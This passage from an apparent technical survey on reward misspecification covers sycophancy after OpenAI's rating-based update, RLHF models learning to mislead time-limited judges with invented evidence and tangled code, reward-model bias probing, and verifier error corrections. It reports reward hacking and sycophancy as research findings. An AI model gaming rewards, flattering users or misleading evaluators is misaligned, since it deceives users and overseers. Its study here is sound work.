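The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later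 called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

The user trial amounted to a test with the same labellers, since users who reward agreement with a thumbs-up will probably also favour an agreeable model in a trial. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, and so strengthened the case for releasing it. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy. Their evidence was vague and came from few people, but it was the only evidence about whether the model met the intended goal.

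Ratings given seconds after an answer also can't show whether the advice turned out well. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The case is weaker as evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison of training with and without the new signal. The ratings are a likely cause, but the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy they produced.

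### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In an older experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured the gap between approval and correctness. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages, comparing a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers with one trained on general chatbot preferences. They trained another small model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests.

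They then paid people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program. To determine which answers were correct, they used readers without time limits for the passage questions and much larger sets of tests for the programs. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct.

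| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after training as before. They still used their full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests a judge would think of. More labels from these judges would have favoured the trained models, although those models were no more accurate.

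Later work cast doubt on the explanation for this behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never saw the passages. The policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the text, so it could increase its reward only by sounding right.

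Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. However, when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance again but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must have made some difference too.

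In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents, and that many developers also have to shorten texts. This fairly describes some labelling, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. The experiment is better evidence about training in which nobody can check the facts than about RLHF in general.

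The dispute is about the training, not the human judgements. The judges could see the passage, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether a model trained with the full text would also mislead people.

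## Finding the wrong feature by controlled changes

Human judges can show that a policy's answers got worse while the proxy reward rose, but their ratings don't show what the reward model overrates. The new answers usually differ from the old ones in many ways at once. They may be longer, sound more confident and contain more lists. To find out which of these raises the score, researchers change one attribute of a response, keep everything else the same, and score both versions. This method, called causal probing, needs only the reward model's scores, so developers can use it before they train any policy.

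### Length as a correlate and as a cause

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can suggest a strong length bias that the reward model doesn't have. Suppose a reward model ignores length and gives 2 points to any answer with a worked example and 0 to any other. If 80 percent of long answers and 20 percent of short ones contain an example, long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 0.4. Despite this gap of 1.2 points, padding an answer would not change its score. If a developer responded by penalizing length, the penalty would fall mostly on answers with worked examples.

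The causal quantity is the average treatment effect:

effect = average of [R(x, y with the attribute) − R(x, y without it)]

Here R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the two versions of y are otherwise identical. In the example, the effect of length is zero. A dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other. Language models do this cheaply, but they also change things they were told to leave alone.

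### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found a way to cancel many of these unwanted changes. One of their tests measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it presumably shouldn't. One review, with typos added, began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. They had GPT-4o rewrite it to start with a consonant. The new version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also fixed the spelling. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, gives a difference of zero.

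The full procedure has four steps:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have a language model switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it switch the attribute back in the new version.
4. Score the two rewrites, subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it, and average over all responses.

The method never uses the original's score. To see why that helps, suppose that length really adds 0.5 points, and that rewriting also tidies the prose, which adds 1 point the first time and nothing after that.

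| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3.0 | 3.5 (short) | 4.0 (long) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short | 2.0 | 3.5 (long) | 3.0 (short) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If half of the dataset is long, the single rewrite's errors happen to cancel, and its average is the correct 0.5. If 80 percent is long, its average is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The double rewrite gives 0.5 for any mix of long and short.

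Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, so GPT-4o fixes as many typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that the side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the reward. If they interact, the method measures the effect of length on tidied answers, which may differ from its effect on the originals.

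The first assumption holds less well for length. A model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts as well as words. If those facts are worth 0.3 points and shortening removes them again, the estimate in the example becomes 0.8. Whether that estimate is wrong depends on what "longer" means, which the rewriting instruction partly determines. Some attributes don't fit a response at all. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

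### Is length bias real?

The double rewrite performed well in tests where the true effect was known or nearly known. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with vowels, the estimates from averages and from single rewrites moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing averages then gave a large estimated effect of length on the classifier's output, while the double rewrite again gave almost none.

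They then applied the method to several leading reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also examined a model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. The double-rewrite estimates indicate that length bias improved less than it first appeared, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

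Eight randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix, all forum answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter, show the size of the correction. Their scores from a reward model called ArmoRM mostly lie between 0.08 and 0.17. The average length effect is 0.019 when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Most of the apparent effect in these examples therefore came from the rewriting, though eight answers are far too few to show that ArmoRM ignores length.

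However, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers. The disagreement about length may come from the choice of models or from how each team defined length, so a finding about one reward model is a poor guide to another.

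### From a feature to a cause

Probing one reward model measures its preference for a feature but doesn't show where that preference came from. Having other scorers judge the same pairs of responses can help identify the source. In this invented example, the designers don't want length to matter.

| Who scores the pairs | Effect of extra length |
|---|---|
| The reward model in use | 0.9 |
| Average of several retrained reward models | 0.6 |
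| The original labellers | 0.4 |
| The designers' intention | 0 |

The first drop, 0.3, is noise. The next, 0.2, is model-class error if it doesn't shrink with larger datasets. The remaining 0.4 is target error. The studies of reward models described here fill in the first row and sometimes a rough version of the last, so they find suspicious features but don't separate noise from misspecification.

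### The goblins in ChatGPT

Developers sometimes look for a specific feature without running a controlled rewrite. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't look alarming at the time. By GPT-5.4 the habit was more common, especially in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language.

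The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the "goblin" mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. But this correlation could have innocent explanations. Nerdy's instructions encourage whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games.

OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

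Matching by task rules out differences in topic, because both outputs answer the same prompt. It is weaker than a controlled rewrite because the rest of the response can still differ. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A controlled test would replace "little goblin" with "little glitch", leave every other word alone and score the response again. OpenAI's account mentions no such test, so the comparison can't distinguish a reward that favours goblins from one that favours playful writing, in which goblins are common. The account also gives the share of datasets with a positive difference, but not the size of the difference.

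Whether the reward favours one word or a whole style matters more for deciding what to fix than for predicting what the policy will do. Training reinforces whole responses, so a word can spread because it accompanies whatever earns the reward, as Egashira and colleagues saw with phrases that accompanied correct answers. But if the reward favours a style, removing one word may just lead the policy to use another in the same style. The company's search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which fits a preference for a style somewhat better than a preference for one word.

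The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words also appeared without them. In a second check, OpenAI tracked the mentions during training with and without the instructions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The instructions can't explain an increase in samples that lack them, so the habit had probably spread from one condition to the other. Something else in training could have raised both rates, though, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

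The habit could also outlast the reward, because developers reuse some model outputs as examples for later training, and a rewarded quirk can enter that data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. The investigation identified a likely source, but it didn't show whether a retrained reward signal would have had the same preference, so it left open whether the fault was noise or misspecification.

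### Features that nobody thought to test

Goblins were on the list of words to check only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked to include them. A probe can't find a feature that nobody proposes, and several recent methods use language models to propose features.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a language model many responses with their scores and ask it which attributes are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute. They count an attribute as a bias if it raises the reward on average but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the version without it. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising attributes for the next round.

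They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time. The search produced 17 candidates across 7 of its 20 topics, and 10 passed a final test on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search found almost by accident. One response contained a typo, so the first candidate was spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40. The search then tried repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred them.

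A more worrying finding for ordinary use is that answers with invented but plausible details scored 2.52 points higher than answers without them when users asked about events that never happened. The judge preferred the invented details in only about 16 percent of comparisons. If a policy learned the reward model's preference, its answers would become more convincing and less true.

A bias can also appear on one kind of prompt and disappear in a broader mix. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found no such preference across a wide range of prompts. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a bias that a policy could exploit on some of them.

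To see what the search might miss, they planted biases in a reward model. The first step found them even when the added reward was small compared with random variation, but it worked poorly when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the attribute. Later rounds can find rarer features, such as the triple spaces. But a policy that never writes triple spaces gains no reward from them, so the number of biases such an audit finds doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

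In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They test each explanation by rewriting the responses. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. Training the explainer on the results raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32 to 48 percent in the best case. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, the share after training ranged from 38 to 48 percent. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so untested explanations of a reward model's scores deserve little trust, although some failures may come from faulty rewrites.

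The same idea works for AI judges. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a system that alters responses using known biases, collects the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts, and uses another model to search those explanations for further biases.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features by analysing the preference labels, without rewriting any responses. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses with a few features from a larger set, and use a language model to name the features. In votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length. Markdown formatting such as headings and lists added 19 points to the win rate. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14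 points.

Finding features that correlate with people's choices helps locate target error, because a reward model that penalizes refusals after training on LMArena votes may be reproducing its labels faithfully. Movva and colleagues' features recover only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance, so they leave some of what drives the labels unidentified. They also caution that the features may not cause people's choices. The same caution applies to *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which looks for features inside the reward model and sorts them by whether they correlate with human preferences.

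### Whether the feature should matter

When a probe proves that a feature raises the reward, this is an error only if the feature should matter less or not at all. We can't tell that from the reward model's scores. For example, OpenAI treated mentions of pigeons as a tic but judged most mentions of frogs legitimate.

He and colleagues list six suspected biases in one reward model, including padding, which few people would defend, and "credibility through quantified uncertainty", which is harder to judge. In their example, a user reports that a model's expected accuracy is about 70 percent, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. The plain answer is "around 70% accuracy". The supposedly biased answer adds that the result will stay close to this with 80 to 90 percent confidence. Nothing in the question supports that percentage, so the addition is a flaw. But the plain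 answer omits the variation the user mentioned, and a reward model would be right to favour an answer that stated it accurately.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count a feature as a bias only if the judge disfavours it, so their definition depends on a judgement of intent. One of their 17 candidates was advice to speak to a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. They considered this undesirable in context, but other designers might want it. A language model judge can also share the reward model's mistakes, as Kohli found with judges from different companies. If both overrate a confident tone, the search will treat confidence as a legitimate quality and discard it as a possible bias.

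### When the data fit more than one reward

If the more informative answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a reward for information and a reward for length predict the same labels. More pairs of this kind won't show which feature is spurious, and neither will a test set drawn from the same source. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known parallel from video games, in which the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

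*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* shows this happening with simulated robots. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons labelled according to the true reward, then used those models to train policies. The reward models had high accuracy on new comparisons in all three tasks, but the policies did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

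| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In almost all of the feeding task's training examples, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. From that side, a smaller distance to the mouth is always better, whether the distance is signed or unsigned. The reward model learned to use signed distance, which keeps decreasing below zero after the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave higher rewards for moving the spoon behind the person's head. The reward model scored the resulting policy at 277 and a policy trained on the true reward at 124, so poor optimization does not explain the behaviour.

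Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task, in which the robot had learned to spin its arm because speed was slightly correlated with reward. It didn't solve the feeding problem, because distance to the mouth does matter there and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between distance and reward. Testing whether distance affects the reward would have missed this error unless the test included positions behind the head.

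Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited comparison data. If people compare every possible stretch of behaviour and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the data determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. They don't constrain the reward of events that are impossible there, which becomes a problem if the policy later works in an environment where those events can happen.

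Randomness in the labels helps reveal how far apart the scores are. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, or else 10, 1.5 and 0. B is better than an even chance of A or C in the first case, but not in the second. Perfectly consistent labellers would give the same ranking in both cases, so their labels couldn't be used to tell the cases apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B 62 percent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so repeated labels reveal the difference.

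This theorem's conclusion is more optimistic than the robot results because the theorem assumes that the comparisons cover everything. If a few training examples had gone behind the head, an enormous number of labels would eventually have corrected the reward, so the error would count as sampling error. Without any such examples, no number of labels would have corrected it. So whether the error is noise or misspecification depends on whether a rare kind of example has a small chance of appearing or no chance, and a developer with a finite dataset often can't tell which.

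Controlled changes partly solve this problem by creating the missing cases. Scoring a long, uninformative answer against a short, informative one shows which of the two features the reward model learned. Someone has to show the labellers the same pair to find out which feature they had in mind.

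## Which remedies fit which cause

Most remedies for a diverging reward reduce one part of the error and leave the rest unchanged. More labels reduce noise, and a different reward model can reduce model-class error. Target error goes away only if developers change what the labels, rubric or checks measure. A remedy aimed at the wrong part usually wastes money and sometimes makes the policy worse.

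### More labels, fewer steps, more caution

For noise in a learned reward model, the obvious remedy is more labels of the same kind, either on new pairs or on the old ones. Suppose labellers pick the worse answer 25 percent of the time. Taking the majority of three votes on a pair cuts the error rate to 16 percent. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate, so a pair with three votes is worth only about 1.9 pairs with one vote each. Labelling three new pairs is therefore a better use of three votes if new pairs are easy to produce. Repeated labels are more useful for finding out why labellers disagree.

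Stopping training early helps only if true quality peaks and then falls. With independent, normally distributed noise, true quality never falls, so stopping at the best of 100 instead of the best of 10,000 would lose almost a full point of it. If there is a peak, developers need an anchor to find it, because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. Early stopping limits the damage from a wrong target but doesn't correct the target. In the earlier example of a policy that divides its effort between accuracy and polish, the best stopping point gives an intended reward of 1.33, while the right target would have given 2.

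A stronger KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a higher penalty restored the score on the physicians' agreed criteria only once the policy had stopped learning. Rad and colleagues recommend the penalty for stability but warn that it can't make a misleading verifier useful.

Developers can also discount rewards that look unreliable, for example by penalizing disagreement within an ensemble. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators rate the same action differently. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, with simulated annotators. The method assumes that the proxy can be far from the intended reward only where disagreement is high. An error that all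 the models and annotators share breaks this assumption.

### Correcting for known error rates

Developers can correct the training signal for a verifier's errors instead of fixing the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections.

The backward correction needs both error rates. It replaces the verifier's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

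corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

where J is again 1 − FPR − FNR. On average, a correct response then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). In its simplest form, it weights an accepted response by FNR and a rejected one by −(1 − FNR). The table shows both corrections with a false-positive rate of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, so J is 0.7.

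| | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted response | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for a correct response | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a wrong response | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

Under the forward correction, training leaves correct responses alone on average and makes wrong ones less likely. The false-positive rate affects the size of the updates but not their direction. Unlike the backward correction, the forward correction doesn't divide by J. At J = 0.1, that division multiplies every reward, and the effects of sampling luck, by ten. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

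A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. For example, a rule-based checker might have rejected 12/36 because the reference answer was 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10 percent of rejections is enough. When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Overturning the wrong rejections directly does about as well. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that rechecks every rejection, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower.

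### How much the corrections really add

In all three columns of the table, an accepted response gets a higher value than a rejected one. If the same error rates apply to every question, the columns differ only by a constant shift and scale. Even without a correction, random errors leave the average direction of training unchanged, so a correction mostly changes the step size. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

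Ordinary GRPO cancels even that when it standardizes the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply the backward correction to a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or replace the noisy standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one. With a published reward model as the verifier, their correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. Other gains ranged from 2 to 5 points in mathematics and from 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

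One of their comparisons suggests that some of these gains may be due to chance. They also tried correcting the rewards in ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation, which by their own algebra should change nothing. Accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with another. They take the drop as evidence that the full correction is necessary, but a difference between two equivalent methods is more likely to be variation between runs. The full correction's gains in the same comparison, 2.7 and 2.8 points, were smaller than that drop.

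Measuring the error rates also requires data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training data, about 1,500 questions, which by their formula is enough to estimate J only to within about 20 percent. The number of examples needed grows with 1/J². Estimating J to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 450 correct and 450 wrong answers for a verifier with J = 0.7, but about 22,000 of each for one with J = 0.1.

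An estimate of a verifier's error rate made before training may not stay accurate. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a verifier accepts more wrong answers as the policy learns to satisfy partial checks. For verifiers whose rejections are reliable, it therefore trains only on rejections and avoids estimating error rates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* similarly objects that corrections assume random errors, while weak programming tests accept the same wrong programs every time.

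More computing power may not be able to replace a correction. Rad and colleagues expect it to make up for random errors as long as J is positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, adding random errors and increasing the number of responses per question. The errors lowered accuracy, and much more compute did not close the gap.

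### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

The corrections fail on a common kind of wrong label. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were wrong answers from the same model. They took these problems from an earlier dataset, which they first had to clean because 16.4 percent of its supposedly wrong answers were right or couldn't be confirmed as wrong.

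In a test with half of the labels wrong, none of five modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO. All five, including the forward correction with the true error rates, ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

Knowing the verifier's overall error rates doesn't help when some reference answers are wrong. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so the false-negative rate for that question is 1. If the verifier also accepts 40 percent of the wrong responses, J for that question is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. Suppose half of the questions are like this and the verifier is perfect on the rest. If both halves have the same mix of correct and wrong responses, the overall rates are 50 percent false negatives and 20 percent false positives, so J is 0.3. A correction based on 0.3 keeps the sign of every advantage, so it still trains the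 policy towards wrong answers on half of the questions.

Zhu and Kang describe the result as a confirmation bias loop. The model already tends to give these wrong answers, so it finds them easily. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than when it was trained on clean labels, and its responses became less varied.

The same problem occurred in human labels. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 372 reference answers were corrected. Across five models, training on the corrected sample raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the original. Models trained on the original labels with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected sample.

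Wrong answers drawn from the policy count as target error, because more labels made the same way would contain the same mistakes. The BIRD errors are harder to classify. Some were probably slips that another annotator wouldn't repeat, and others may reflect ambiguous questions that most annotators would misread. Checking and correcting the labels works in both cases, so a developer who is able to do this doesn't need to classify the errors first.

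### Changing the reward model or its data

If the labels reflect the right preference but the reward model hasn't learned it, developers can use a larger reward model, a different base model, or better-chosen training data. Larger reward models were more robust in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a better trained policy. Gupta and Joshi mention that xVerify, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

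Data from the current policy can help more because it covers the responses that training now produces. In the robot feeding task, the reward model favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head. Labels on the policy's own attempts would have supplied the missing examples.

Gupta and Joshi tested this idea on language model judges that accepted meaningless strings. They searched for such strings and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original judges disappeared. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time, so one round of fine-tuning is not enough.

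New labels on the policy's responses fix the reward model's error only if the labellers can recognize it. If they like long, confident answers, having them label more responses will strengthen the reward model's preference for such answers.

### Changing what the reward expresses

The remedy for target error is different instructions, more knowledgeable labellers, a new rubric or a better check. Small repairs can be effective when the errors are concentrated. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst sets of unit tests in the leaky-test study removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Repairs also need checking. In another study they cite, 61.9 percent of the new tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected correct programs.

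*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a repair for rubrics. It sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding on tests. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, and an answer that triggers it, for example by delaying urgent care, loses the group's points regardless of what else it contains.

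An invented example shows how grouping changes the incentive. Suppose that three criteria have a weight of 1 each. A policy states the emergency referral in 10 percent of its answers, lists warning signs in 80 percent and mentions hydration in 50 percent. Under a sum, mentioning hydration 10 percentage points more often adds 0.1 to the average reward, and so does stating the referral 10 points more often. If the three form one group with a weight of 3, and the policy meets them independently, the gain from hydration is

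3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

and the gain from the referral is 3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. The policy now gains five times as much from improving the criterion it usually misses.

Developers can check these incentives before training by editing existing answers and measuring how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied four edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. For comparison, a harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about 1 point.

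| Edit | Ordinary rubric | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Leaving out an answer's most important advice and naming one extra item instead could raise its score under the ordinary rubric, but did not under ProRubric.

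After training with ProRubric, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 instead of 26.0 on the physicians' agreed criteria, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 instead of 29.5. The smaller model also scored slightly higher on the detailed criteria. But it had scored 54.1 on the agreed criteria before training, so ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the loss. Having the judge give one overall score for the original checklist did about as well, so the failure clauses may have added little to the score on the agreed criteria.

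In medicine, the simpler approach of training the smaller model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, did better. The imitation-trained model scored above the untrained model on the agreed criteria and level with ProRubric on the detailed ones, but lower on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark (59.5 percent compared with 65.1). When developers have good examples but no trustworthy score, training on the examples may be better than optimizing against a score.

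### Mixing in an exact checker

Sometimes an exact check exists but takes too many resources to run on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional exact checks could correct training with a flawed verifier. In their arithmetic experiment, they alternated between the exact check and the flawed verifier.

When the flawed verifier alone made accuracy level off, using the exact checker every 10 steps kept accuracy improving, though training was slower than with exact checks throughout. When the flawed verifier caused a collapse, an exact check every 10 steps only slowed the collapse. Preventing it took an exact check every 2 steps.

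In most cases, the policy still learned to trigger the false rewards and combined the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every response contained the trigger, the flawed verifier gave no training signal, so the policy learned only from the steps with exact checks.

In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses per step, checking every tenth step takes 12,800 exact checks, and checking every second step takes 64,000. A slow program might handle either number, but a panel of pharmacists could not handle even the smaller one. If a false reward threatens to cause a collapse, repairing the verifier is usually more practical than running this many exact checks.

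### When removing one bias strengthens another

Subtracting a penalty for a feature that a reward model is known to overrate can go wrong, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a strong reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

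| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

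Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes up words, and that the reward model scores unhedged answers as confident. Optimization then shifted from length to confidence. This explains the higher confidence well, but not all of the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. The strongest penalty was severe, since cutting 34 tokens raised the reward by 2.7 points, enough to raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 94 percent. A milder penalty might have done less harm.

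The same thing could happen with other biases. For example, a penalty on mentioning goblins might lead a policy that earns reward for whimsy to write about raccoons instead. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it didn't in the training experiment.

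### Why a fixed test set misses the change

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias was removed or relocated. An invented example shows why. A reward model adds bonuses for length and confidence to the true quality, and a developer removes the length bonus.

| Response | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Reward before | Reward after |
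|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and padded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Short and accurate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
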